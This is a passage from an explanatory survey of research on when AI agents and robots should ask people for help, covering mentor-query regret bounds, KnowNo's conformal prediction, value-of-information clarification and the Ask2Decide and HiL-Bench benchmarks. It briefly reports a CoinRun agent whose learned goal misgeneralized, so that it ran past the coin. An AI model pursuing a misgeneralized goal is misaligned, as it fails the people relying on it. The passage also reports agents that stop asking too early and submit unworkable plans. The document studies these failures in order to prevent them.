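2. The second patient scores 33. The program draws the cut-off of 80 and again proposes to treat. The doctor treated a patient three points away, so the program treats this one without asking.
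3. The third patient scores 32. The program draws the cut-off of 20 and proposes to withhold the drug. It has no record of the doctor withholding it from anyone, so it asks, and the doctor treats the patient.
4. The fourth patient scores 50. The program also checks some patients at random, and this is one of them. The doctor treats the patient, so the cut-offs of 20 and 40 lose weight.
5. Much later, a patient scores 58. The program draws the cut-off of 40 and proposes to withhold the drug. The doctor once withheld it from a patient who scored 62, only four points away, so the program withholds it without asking. The doctor would have treated this patient, but the mistake adds at most four percentage points of risk.

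The proof follows from the two parts of the algorithm. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each, so

regret ≤ number of mistakes × L × familiarity distance

The algorithm shortens the familiarity distance as T grows. With a million patients, scores rescaled from 0 to 1, and L equal to 1, the distance is 1/10,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, Hedge makes about 100 mistakes, which add a total risk of about 1%.

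Random checks account for about one patient in ten, and the familiarity test adds fewer queries than that. The test triggers a query only when the program's proposal is wrong, which is rare, or when it is right but the patient is far from every recorded case with the same action. Only a limited number of cases can be that far apart.

Simple rules aren't enough without local generalization. Suppose the doctor treats only patients in one narrow range of scores, and every departure from her rule is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks will almost certainly cause a catastrophe because it never asks about a patient in that range, even if the scores are spread evenly.

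### When today's action changes tomorrow's choices

The first model compares agent and mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalize an agent for getting into a worse situation than the mentor would have. This matters when actions affect later inputs, as when a patient's dose today affects her test results tomorrow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which some moves are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

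An example with two actions illustrates the problem. One action leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell, where they are low forever. Some older definitions of regret compare an agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state. By those definitions, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible. The new definition compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and each takes its own actions.

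The algorithm needs no changes for this. Because it never uses payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. That includes functions based on the chance of moving to particular states, so the agent must tend to reach much the same states as the mentor. If the agent's added risk is at most R and each round's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward over T rounds. The factor of T arises because one mistake can reduce the reward in every later round. Since R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per round.

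According to Plaut and colleagues, two earlier papers guaranteed high rewards with a mentor's help in such settings, but only for a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one. The new result allows infinitely many states. However, in one of the earlier papers, by Vanessa Kosoy, the agent can become better than its mentor, provided the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. The new result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

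### Agents that asked too late

The theorems assume that the agent can measure distances between cases perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent recognizes an unfamiliar situation in CoinRun, a video game whose player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running because it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

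The researchers gave this agent a helper, a second program trained on the test levels. In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It collected more coins than it did alone, but it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unfamiliar place.

Trinh and colleagues then used a separate program to detect unusual scenes, which helped most when it worked from the agent's internal representation of the screen. But an agent that asked for help equally often at random times did about as well as this version and significantly better than the one that asked when unsure. The researchers suspect random queries helped because many came early in the level, before the agent could go wrong.

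To find out what was missing, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The researchers conclude that the agent did not represent the coin internally, probably because it could succeed in training without doing so. A familiarity test based on a representation that leaves out the coin can't detect that the coin has moved.

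*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this problem with simulated experts in several kinds of environment. The agents must learn when to hand over control to an expert, although they have no contact with one during training.

### Real mentors and finite deployments

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the doctor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and the theorem guarantees that the program will do almost as well. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent. The off-switch game shows when a machine should overrule a person who makes mistakes, but here the agent can't observe payoffs that would reveal the mentor's mistakes. Using two doctors with different cut-offs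 would also violate the assumption that the mentor follows one fixed rule.

The algorithm also has no fallback if the mentor doesn't answer. Friday could take back control of a decision after a time limit, but the blood-thinner program asks the mentor because it has no good basis for deciding alone. Plaut and colleagues list learning without a mentor as future work and suggest that agents might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic.

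Even with a perfect mentor, the theorems describe what happens as T grows without limit. The 2024 paper gives exact limits for a simpler algorithm that handles one measurement, such as the clotting score. It divides the range into intervals, asks once in each and reuses the answer there. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half, so that it has to ask again in at least one of the halves. With L equal to 1 on the rescaled score, one cut-off, and one suitable choice of interval size, the limits are:

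| Number of patients | Most it will need to ask about | Most it can add to the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% | 12.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 50% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.04 |

A hospital with 1,000 patients would gain little from this guarantee, although the program might do better in practice. Each row describes a separate plan, with intervals chosen for that number of patients. The added risk is smaller in each successive row, but within a single deployment it grows with every mistake.

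Halving the limit on the share of queries requires a much larger increase in rounds when the agent uses more measurements. With ten measurements, it takes over four trillion times as many rounds under the 2024 theorem and about four million times as many under the 2025 one, ignoring logarithms. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It suggests starting the agent with a set of past cases so that it wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

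## A kitchen robot and an ambiguous request: rules for when to ask

A woman in an office kitchen tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot could guess, but a metal bowl may damage the microwave or start a fire. It could check every request with her, but then it might not save her any effort.

The blood-thinner program had to learn almost everything from its doctor. A robot that plans with a large language model (LLM) starts with a good deal of knowledge about bowls and microwaves, because the model has learned from a huge amount of text. But an LLM can give a high probability to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system that determines when a robot should ask a person for help.

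### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

An LLM gives a probability to every possible next word. KnowNo could in principle compare plans by the probability of their full wording, but that would favour short sentences, because each extra word multiplies the total by another number below one. It would also divide a plan's probability among the different ways of phrasing it. KnowNo avoids both problems in three steps:

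1. The LLM reads a description of the kitchen, the request and a few examples from other situations, and writes four different options for what to do next.
2. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. It asks the LLM which option is correct and records the probability of each letter from A to E.

Suppose the LLM gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to the other three options combined. These numbers may not match how often the LLM is right, so the robot can't assume they are accurate.

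### 400 examples and the 341st score

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past examples to decide which options a model can safely rule out. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example tasks and labelled the right option in each. Every example then gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the LLM gave to the right option

A score near 0 means that the LLM favoured the right option, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. If the user accepts failure in 15% of tasks, the next step is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

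⌈(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15)⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 341st smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. At the microwave, it keeps both bowls and drops the other three options. Because more than one option is left, it asks which bowl she means. If she had said "the plastic bowl", the LLM might have given that option 0.90. It would then have been the only one left, and the robot would have gone ahead.

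This works because a new task from the same source as the 400 examples has a score that is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions. The robot keeps the right option whenever that score is no higher than the cut-off, which happens with a probability of at least 341/401, just over 85%. Setting the cut-off at position 340 would give just under 85%.

This argument holds even if the LLM's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor LLM often gives the right option a low probability, so the robot has to keep more options and ask more often.

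The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples the researchers could have collected. With the 341st smallest score as the cut-off, nearly half of those sets would give a success rate slightly below 85%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut-off, by their formula the 357th smallest score, which reaches the target for 99% of possible sets.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If the robot kept the right option 85% of the time at each of three independent steps, it would keep it at all three only 61% of the time. KnowNo treats each whole task as one example and gives it the score of its worst step. The robot uses the resulting cut-off at every step, so the 85% applies to the whole task.

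### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google LLM. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague requests, such as to move "a few blocks" or put one "next to the green bowl". Of the methods tested, KnowNo stayed closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. They mainly compared it with Simple Set, a rule that takes options from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate.

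They also ran experiments with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen.

| Task and target | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
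| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers tuned Simple Set to plan as successfully as KnowNo, so the important difference is in the last column. Both methods asked often because the tests contained many ambiguous requests, and a robot in ordinary use might ask less. The researchers also tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM 2 on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot. The plan was still correct 87% of the time, but KnowNo asked for help in 86% of tasks. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, and KnowNo compensated by asking more.

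### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over many tasks, so it doesn't mean the robot has an 85% chance of choosing the right bowl. If one task in ten involved the microwave, the robot could get all of those wrong and all the others right, and its 90% success rate would still meet the target.

The guarantee also holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the examples. A robot moved to a home with different objects and habits would need new examples. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The person must also answer truthfully, and the robot must have a correct description of the objects around it and be able to carry out its plan. The kitchen robot planned correctly in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, and the guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a correct plan.

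KnowNo also keeps the number of options small, which is different from asking as few questions as possible. A choice between two bowls and a choice among four both interrupt the person once. Ren and colleagues suggest reducing the number of interruptions as future work.

### Teams of robots and hidden probabilities

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams. If each of five robots has ten possible actions, treating the team as one robot gives 100,000 combinations. In their planner, the robots choose in turn, each with its own set of options. If one robot's set contains more than one option, the team restarts the round in a different order, and asks a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. The person can also see which robot needs help. Wang and colleagues report fewer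 requests for help than when a single planner controls the whole team, especially with larger teams.

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which many companies that sell access to LLMs don't provide. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the LLM give numerical ratings, at each step, of how confident it is in its next action and how much important detail the request leaves out. The agent asks for clarification only when the second rating passes a threshold. A robot choosing between fifty similar shirts may have low confidence in its choice even when the request is clear, and asking about the request wouldn't help. This method doesn't have KnowNo's guarantee, and its threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

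### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Suppose a robot is 80% sure what someone wants, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, acting without asking has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A correct answer would save that 0.2, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should act. If the penalty for a mistake is 100, a correct answer is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the robot should ask, even though it is still 80% sure.

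In general, if the robot's confidence is p, a mistake costs L and a question costs c, it should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c/L. With a query cost of 0.5, the right threshold is 50% when a mistake costs 1, and 99.5% when it costs 100. A fixed threshold of 85% is right only if a mistake costs about 3.3. An engineer could tune the threshold for one kind of task, but a kitchen robot may pour a drink one minute and use the microwave the next.

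A confidence rule can also pick the wrong action. Suppose a woman asks the robot to throw away "the jar". One jar holds stale jam, and the other holds a sourdough starter that she has kept alive for years. The robot assigns an 80% probability to the starter being the one she means. Wrongly throwing away the jam would be a loss of 1, because she could still throw away the starter herself later, but wrongly throwing away the starter would be a loss of 100. So throwing away the starter has an expected loss of 20, and throwing away the jam has an expected loss of 0.8. If the robot couldn't ask, it should throw away the jam, even though she probably meant the starter. But asking has a loss of only 0.5, so it should ask. A robot with a 75% confidence threshold would throw away the starter without asking.

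### Estimating what a question is worth

Howard's contractor knew the probabilities of every cost and rival bid, but an assistant that receives a request in ordinary language has to estimate everything. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to make most of these estimates. Suppose the counter now holds three bowls of leftovers, all safe for the microwave, and someone asks the robot to heat "the bowl". Heating the right bowl is worth 10, heating a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 1.

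1. The agent lists the candidate intentions, which here are the plastic, glass and ceramic bowls.
2. The LLM gives each a probability, say 60%, 25% and 15%.
3. The agent works out the value of acting now. Heating the plastic bowl is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
4. The LLM writes some possible questions and predicts how a person with each intention would answer. If the question is "Is it the plastic bowl?", the answer is "yes" with probability 60%.
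5. The LLM estimates the probabilities again for each possible answer. After "yes", acting is worth 10. After "no", the glass bowl has a probability of 62.5%, so acting is worth 6.25. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.25 = 8.5, and the question is worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5.
6. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, then repeats the process. It stops and acts when no question is worth more than it costs.

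"Which of the three bowls is it?" would be worth 4, so the agent would ask that instead if it were on the list. If heating the right bowl were worth only 1, the same question would be worth 0.4, and the agent would heat the plastic bowl without asking.

Like Expected Myopic Gain, this rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are valuable only together.

### Animals, diseases, flights and shopping

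Dong and colleagues tested the method on a game in which the agent identifies something by asking yes/no questions. It had to pick either an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or a patient's illness from a list of 15, for 10 points. This table gives the results with GPT-4.1, as total points for ten animals and one diagnosis, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Strategy | Each question costs 0.01 | Each question costs 0.05 |
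|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LLM decides for itself when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The researchers picked the best threshold and the best number of questions after trying several. That favours those two strategies, because a new user wouldn't know which settings to choose. The value-of-information agent needed no such tuning and still came first or a close second.

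In one pair of games, the value-of-information agent had to guess an animal and diagnose a patient. It stopped after eight questions about the animal and guessed correctly at only 55% confidence, because another question wasn't worth 0.05. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have continued to question 17. With the patient, that rule would have stopped at question nine with the wrong diagnosis, while the agent continued to question 13 and diagnosed the patient correctly.

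The results elsewhere were mixed. In a test of choosing flights for a user, the agent scored 0.35 with about 1.5 questions, while always asking three, the best fixed number, scored 0.32. In an online shopping test, it did no better than the best alternatives. When each question carried a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52, below the 0.54 for never asking.

With another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues report their largest advantage in the guessing game, 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. A second table in the paper gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model, game and penalty, so the size of the advantage is doubtful. When the penalty was 0.20, the agent lost 0.96 points, while an agent that asked nothing lost none. With correct probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, because the agent asks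 only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The LLM probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

### Intentions nobody listed in advance

The guessing game supplies a complete list of possible answers, but most requests don't come with a list of what the person might mean. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that has the LLM write the list. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the LLM might suggest that the user means the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. It suggests five intentions and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR converts the scores into probabilities. The LLM then writes five possible questions and simulates one reply to each question for each intention. For every simulated reply,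 it drafts a final answer, and the same LLM scores that answer against each intention.

REVOIR also considers whether the user can correct a wrong answer. In the example of the three bowls, the robot could hold up the plastic bowl instead of asking. If that was the wrong bowl, as it would be 40% of the time, she would say which one she wanted. If correcting the robot takes her as much effort as answering a question, holding up the bowl takes 0.4 units of her effort on average and asking takes 1. This works only when a wrong first attempt does no harm. If the robot has already put the metal bowl in the microwave, a correction may come too late.

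The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, and had another LLM mark the final answers from 0 to 1. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, using the best setting for each method:

| Method | First answer is final: questions | Score | User can correct: questions and corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
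| Reasons step by step, then decides | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |

The differences in score are small, since even an LLM that rephrased the right answer scored only 0.619. The differences in effort are larger. When users could correct it, REVOIR needed fewer exchanges in total than the other methods. An agent that took a majority vote among 20 attempts scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, which was higher than REVOIR, but it processed over three times as much text.

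One LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored higher by hedging than with any of the methods that asked questions. It answered at once, listing the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize length. A list takes little effort to read, but a robot that has to choose one bowl can't hedge this way.

In a second test, an agent planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences and asked roughly two questions per task. An LLM trained to ask questions satisfied 42.9% with nine to ten questions, and one that always asked satisfied 50.8% with 22. Much of REVOIR's advantage came from keeping a separate probability for each preference. When it compared complete sets of preferences and had no examples to learn from, it satisfied about 35%, roughly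 the same as an LLM that reasoned step by step.

### Rewarding information alone

The information-gain method in the table is the same as REVOIR, except that the reward is for certainty about the user's intention instead of for a good final answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the only reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth.

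The two measures can rank questions differently. With the three bowls, "Is it the plastic bowl?" supplies 0.97 bits on average, and "Is it the glass bowl?" supplies 0.81. Both are worth 2.5, because the robot chooses the right bowl equally often after asking either one. "Is the food for you or a guest?" might supply a full bit, but it is worth nothing if the robot would heat the same bowl either way.

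Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use information gain to train an LLM that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. After a question and its answer, the reward is

average log P(user's goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(user's goal | conversation)

where the averages are over the words of the goal. Staying silent earns 0. The formula has no term for stakes or for the user's time. A question that settles the colour of a shirt can earn as much as one that settles which flight to cancel.

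Still, Deng and colleagues report that the success rate improved by an average of 3.7% across five LLMs, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. In one set of tests, adding an untrained questioner reduced the success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%, while the trained one raised it to 17.8% and asked less than a third as often. A practical advantage of their method is that nobody has to assign a utility to each outcome. Leaving out utilities works best when most missing facts matter about equally.

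### Where the utilities come from

The researchers chose the utilities for the guessing game. They made a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal, but they could have chosen 1,000 times. REVOIR gets its utilities from an LLM judge that scores every answer between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer about a film is worth as much as a perfect answer about a drug dose unless someone changes the scale. Users can set the penalty for taking up their time. In the tests with factual questions, messages had no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty rose beyond it.

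Someone must also tell the kitchen robot how much worse a fire is than a cold lunch, but a rough figure is often enough. If the robot is 80% confident and the penalty for asking is 0.5, it should ask whenever the penalty for a mistake is more than 2.5. If the true penalty for a mistake is 100 and the designers guess 20, the robot still asks, but if they guess 2, it acts without asking and incurs an average penalty of 20 instead of 0.5.

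### When the probabilities are wrong

Overconfidence can do similar harm. If the LLM is too sure of one interpretation, the agent will undervalue the person's answer, like the hospital program that was wrongly sure of a match. KnowNo would have some protection, because similar errors among its 400 examples would have moved the cut-off and made it ask more often. The value-of-information methods use the LLM's probabilities without adjustment. Dong and colleagues found these reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, where mistakes were more serious. An engineer could first check the probabilities against labelled examples, but the method would then lose some of the convenience of needing no tuning.

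The simulated answers may be wrong too. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user reply "just go with your best guess" or something similar one time in five, REVOIR still gave the best answers in the tests where its first answer was final. The researchers also asked people to judge some of the conversations. These judges agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where it had rejected the answer. Real users might therefore accept answers that the simulated user rejected, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with real users.

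None of these calculations can value asking about a possibility that isn't on the list. The person at the microwave may want the robot to heat a bowl that is still in the fridge. An agent that has listed only the bowls on the counter may then ask which of those she means, or may be confident enough to heat one without asking. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers such cases only if the LLM gives it enough probability for KnowNo to keep it.

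## A dispatcher's unwritten facts: whether language-model agents ask the right questions

A dispatcher asks an LLM agent to plan this morning's door-to-door rides for two vehicles, keeping the total distance as short as possible. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot. The dispatcher knows that it has to be back by 10:00 today but hasn't mentioned this. Nothing in the agent's records suggests there is anything to ask about, whereas the kitchen robot could see two bowls on the counter.

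*From Questions to Decisions* uses these rides as the leading example in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. Tang, Fan and colleagues released it in November 2026 and describe it as ongoing work. In each task, an *operator* such as the dispatcher knows a few facts that are missing from the request and the records. The agent can question the operator, run a solver (a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem) and submit a plan.

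The missing facts are ordinary. For example, the staff know that their vans hold at most 60 crates, but nobody wrote it down. A truck broke down this morning, or a customer has just placed a large order. A carer's certificate has lapsed, but the records still list her as qualified.

The operator answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "Any other constraints?" yields no information, while asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" yields the 10:00 deadline. The operator can send up to 15 messages. The agent is told that its first plan counts, so it should ask before it plans. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, and the researchers score the last version separately.

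### What it costs not to know

Tang and colleagues first give every plan a loss between 0 and 1. An *infeasible* plan, one that nobody could carry out under today's conditions, has a loss of 1. For any other plan,

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan

with a maximum of 1. They then suppose that the agent doesn't know whether a particular fact holds and has to settle on one plan anyway:

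regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

This is called *minimax regret*. It is the loss that even the safest plan might incur.

Suppose the shortest plan that fits the records is 100 km long, and the shortest plan that also gets vehicle 1 back by 10:00 is 135.3 km.

| Plan | Loss if vehicle 1 has until 11:40 | Loss if it has until 10:00 | Worse of the two |
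|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135.3 km | 0.353 | 0 | 0.353 |

The longer plan is safer, so the regret is 0.353, the value Tang and colleagues' solver gives this fact. If the same plan is best whether or not a fact holds, the regret is 0 and the agent gains nothing by asking.

Unlike the value of information, minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an early return, it would choose the 100 km plan, and not asking would lose it 0.01 on average. This average loss is highest, at about 0.26, when the chance is 26%. The regret of 0.353 therefore overstates the value of the answer, whatever the agent believes. But calculating the regret doesn't require an estimate of how often dispatchers call vehicles back early.

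A fact can also greatly reduce profit without being worth asking about. In another task, the agent plans a blend of ingredients for a candy maker, whose best possible profit today is $2,800. If the price of glucose syrup hadn't changed, the best profit would be $3,250, but the same blend is best at either price, so the regret is 0. If the price of maltose hadn't changed, the best profit would be $5,110. The maltose price does change the best blend, but its regret is only 0.093, because most of the fall in profit would happen whatever the firm made.

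### Facts that gain and lose value

Tang and colleagues calculate each fact's regret twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that has learned all the other hidden facts. For the rides, the two figures can be very different:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
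| Rides have a 25-minute limit | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these facts only rules out plans, so its regret is the proportion by which it lengthens the shortest plan. Having to get vehicle 1 back by 10:00 makes the shortest plan 35.3% longer when the agent starts from the records alone, but just 0.7% longer once the agent has allowed for the other facts.

By contrast, learning about the 25-minute ride limit alone changes nothing, because a shortest plan based on the records already obeys it. After the agent has allowed for the other facts, the shortest plan breaks the limit, and obeying it makes the plan 14.1% longer. One possible reason is that when vehicle 1 has to finish early, vehicle 2 takes on more stops and its passengers stay aboard longer.

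As with the contractor's two facts, the agent can't value each question separately. If it did, it would correctly start with vehicle 1's deadline but see no reason to ask about a ride limit. It has to solve the problem again after each answer to find out that the limit has become important.

Low regret doesn't mean the agent can safely ignore a fact. The 0.007 is what an agent would lose by hedging with a slightly longer plan that works with either deadline. If it instead picked the shortest plan without considering an early return, vehicle 1 would be late and the loss would be 1.

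### Look-alike facts

Vehicle 2's deadline is a control. It sounds as important as vehicle 1's, but the same plan is best with or without it. Tang and colleagues call such facts *twins*. The 43 tasks contain 235 hidden facts, of which 131 change the best plan and 95 are twins. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often, while one that reasons about its plan should learn more of the facts that change the best plan. For instance, if its draft brings vehicle 1 back at 11:20 and vehicle 2 at 10:15, an earlier deadline is more likely to be a problem for vehicle 1.

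However, the agent can't know the answer before it asks. Vehicle 2's deadline turned out to be 10:40, which made no difference, but it might have been 9:30. So asking about it could be sensible even though the answer was useless, and an ideal agent would uncover some twins too. Tang and colleagues partly allow for this in some tasks by calculating regret over several plausible values of a fact. They suggest building an agent that ranks its questions by regret, but they haven't tested one. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how large the gap between useful facts and twins should be.

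### Four models, mostly unworkable first plans

The smallest tasks ask the agent to choose among six or seven listed plans. The largest involve many flights, ships or work orders. Tang and colleagues tested four LLMs, each with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Last plan infeasible | Useful facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
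|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the researchers gave the models every hidden fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of first plans were infeasible. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. Missing information was therefore the main problem, although large tasks were also hard to solve. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 on 17 of the 19 largest tasks even with every fact.

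The three models that asked regularly learned useful facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than they learned twins. On the same 17 large tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

These percentages are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for useful facts and 30% to 53% for twins, and the two intervals also overlap for Gemini and DeepSeek. The preference might be close to zero or larger than it looks. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between 58% and 5% or more of plans failing.

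The models also stopped asking too soon. Questions were free until the operator had sent 15 messages, and free information can't leave an agent worse off on average, so the agents had good reason to use all 15. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked roughly four questions. But asking more would not always have been enough. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 15 questions on each of the two hardest tasks, and its first plan for each still failed.

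The rule against general questions makes the test harder than the same job would be in many real offices, and it probably raises the failure rates. A new employee would probably ask the dispatcher, "Is anything different today?", and a helpful dispatcher would mention vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues forbid such questions because a single one could reveal every hidden fact. The rule lets them see which facts an agent asks about.

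The agents' last plans are a weaker measure of how well they ask questions, because an agent can also repair its plan by trial and error after the operator rejects it. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part. That is useful if the dispatcher checks the plan before the vehicles leave, but not if nobody notices the error until a passenger is left waiting in the street.

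### How people answer, and how simulated people do

Each time an agent attempts a benchmark task, someone has to answer its questions, and most researchers use an LLM for this. To see whether that choice matters, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. The participants weren't dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them the hidden facts, an automatic check of each plan and optional hints about which fact a question concerned.

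The participants wrote short replies, averaging 24 characters excluding spaces and punctuation, compared with 35 for an LLM that had only the facts and the rules. The difference was larger in replies to wrong plans, where 43% of people's replies rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of the LLM's. For example, a person might write "no, that won't work", while the LLM would write that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

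An agent that gets the LLM's reply can fix the plan without having thought of the right question. This may explain why the agent's first plans were worse with the simulated operator than with people, but its last plans were slightly better. With the LLM, 48.5% of first plans and 6.1% of last plans were infeasible, compared with 33% and 7.6% with people.

The researchers then built a second simulated operator that imitates the participants. It picks a type of reply at random, at the rates they had observed, then selects the facts to include and words the reply in the style of real examples. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. On 11 measures of its replies, it differed from the participants about half as much as the ordinary LLM did. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented. In one case, its reply mentioned a football match but not that the person therefore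 couldn't attend.

This second version played the operator in the main test. Replacing it with the ordinary LLM didn't change the main result. On the 24 smaller tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted an infeasible first plan 16 times with the operator modelled on people and 14 times with the ordinary one. When the operator gave all the facts in its first message, the model did so only once or twice.

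The 43% comes from people playing a role. They had no passengers of their own to worry about, and the researchers had asked them to answer only specific questions. A real dispatcher who could see that vehicle 1 was going to be late might simply say so. But the ordinary LLM had the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain why it volunteered so much more information.

### Gaps that appear halfway through the work

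In Ask2Decide, the agent has to decide which of many possible facts to ask about. HiL-Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, tests whether an agent notices that it lacks information it can't do without. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks and put three to five *blockers* into each. A blocker is a gap in the instructions that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing:

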